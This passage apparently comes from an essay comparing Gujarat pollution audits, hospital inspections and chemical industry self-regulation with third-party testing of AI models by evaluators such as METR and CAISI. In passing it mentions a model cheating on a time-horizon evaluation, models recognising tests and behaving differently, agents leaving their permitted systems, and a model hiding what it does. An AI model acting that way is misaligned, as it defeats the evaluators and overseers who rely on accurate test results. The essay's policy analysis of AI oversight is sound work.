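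These results cover only the week of a visit, so they don't show whether accreditation makes a hospital better in general. A literature review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies that looked at patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none and no study found harm overall. The studies linking accreditation to lower mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and several compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly. Well-run hospitals probably do better on both standards and mortality, so the reviewed studies are weaker evidence of causation than the comparison between weeks.

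### Few developers and few evaluators

The federal inspection trial included more than 13,000 workplaces but could not quite establish an effect of 3%. A trial with ten AI developers could detect only a huge effect, so these studies' methods mostly won't work for studying whole AI companies.

Random repeat checks could still work on smaller units. The Gujarat researchers selected individual readings to repeat, and an AI tester could do the same with evaluations. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, so a second body repeating a random fifth of them would have done about eight. That is too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but enough to make every tester expect a check.

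Random assignment of evaluators is harder. Few organisations can test frontier models, so a lottery might assign virologists to examine a system for monitoring AI agents. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this problem in financial auditing and suggest that assignments there might last several years. For AI, an evaluator might be picked at random from the two or three qualified for a particular job and kept for a few model releases.

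One advantage of a small market is that everybody knows everybody's reputation. METR would lose far more by publishing an invented result than an obscure audit firm in Surat would, and its staff chose the work because they worry about AI. False reports are therefore unlikely to be anywhere near as common as they were in Gujarat. Evaluators are more likely to shade their reports, for example by leaving out a criticism of the developer that they could have defended. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but they think recent American experience shows that it isn't enough without oversight.

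### Products that change within days

The engineers in Gujarat arrived a week or two after the auditor and measured the same boiler. An AI developer may have changed its filters several times by then, as OpenAI did between UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 and the launch. A second tester who got a different result would not know whether the first had made a mistake or the product had changed.

A fairly easy technical solution to this problem is for the developer to store an exact copy of the tested model and its safeguards. A second team could then repeat the test months later under identical conditions. A chimney can't be copied this way, so repeat checks could be more exact in AI than they were in Gujarat. They would show whether the first test was accurate, but not whether the version on sale was safe. Checking that requires a new test, or the automated monitoring of product changes that Brundage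 and colleagues recommend.

### No agreed measure of harm

The accuracy bonus depended on a number that the auditor and the engineer could both measure. Some AI safety questions come close to this, since two teams can try the same jailbreaks on the same model and compare how many succeed. But METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating. In a case like that, a bonus for agreeing with a second tester would partly reward using the same counting rules, and both testers could still be wrong.

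Bonuses therefore seem the hardest of the four reforms to transfer to AI. Repeat checks transfer better because they can expose carelessness or a concealed result even when experts disagree about what the result means. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader version, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator could already do this to auditors who filed false reports, but they kept filing them, so the new body would have to repeat some of the evaluators' work itself.

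### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

METR, UK AISI and CAISI don't depend on developers' fees, so they don't have the conflict of interest that central payment removed for auditors in Gujarat. But they do need access from developers, and that need can influence them much as a fee would. An AI developer that dislikes an evaluator can usually decline to work with it again, whereas a plant in Gujarat had to admit the auditor it was assigned, even a strict one.

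The important part of the Gujarat reform for AI is that plants lost the right to choose their auditors. The newer AI arrangements mostly leave that right with the developer, who hires the auditor under both the White House accord and the Illinois law. Gujarat's old system worked in the same basic way, and it also had independent firms, compulsory reports and severe penalties on paper. Its failure in one state, with one kind of audit, doesn't prove that the Illinois law will fail too. But it is a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, or at least to repeat some of the auditor's tests, before relying on the results.

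Someone with authority would have to impose such a change. In Gujarat, the regulator approved the reforms under study and was part of the research team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. American AI testing is voluntary, so CAISI could at most propose a lottery and see which developers agreed. The careful ones might accept first, which would bring back the selection effect the lottery was supposed to remove.

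### Disasters too rare to count

Injuries and deaths in hospitals are common enough for their rates to be compared, but the worst outcomes that AI evaluators worry about have not happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that good audits would halve it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, without audits, and 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, with them. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the audits worked.

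King and Lenox faced the same difficulty with chemical accidents and studied routine emissions instead. AI researchers can likewise count smaller failures, such as successful jailbreaks or cases where an agent leaves its permitted systems. This is reasonable as long as the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. A company can get better at stopping ordinary misuse without getting better at noticing a model that hides what it is doing.

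### Consequences and the length of a visit

Two lessons seem to apply fairly well despite these differences, because they depend more on people's incentives than on the product. The first is that an accurate report changes behaviour mainly when it has consequences. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution where the regulator punished it, while Responsible Care's members, who faced no penalty, showed no measurable improvement from joining. CAISI's published agreements attach no consequence to a bad result, which matters most for expensive precautions that customers can't see.

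If hospital staff are more careful while inspectors are present, engineers at an AI company may be too, and a short visit would then give evaluators too good an impression of ordinary practice. AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the options for evaluators working inside AI companies, and point out that on-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The continuous access they prefer could make the extra care habitual, or staff could get used to the evaluators and relax. The hospital study doesn't show which is more likely, because it covered only temporary inspections.
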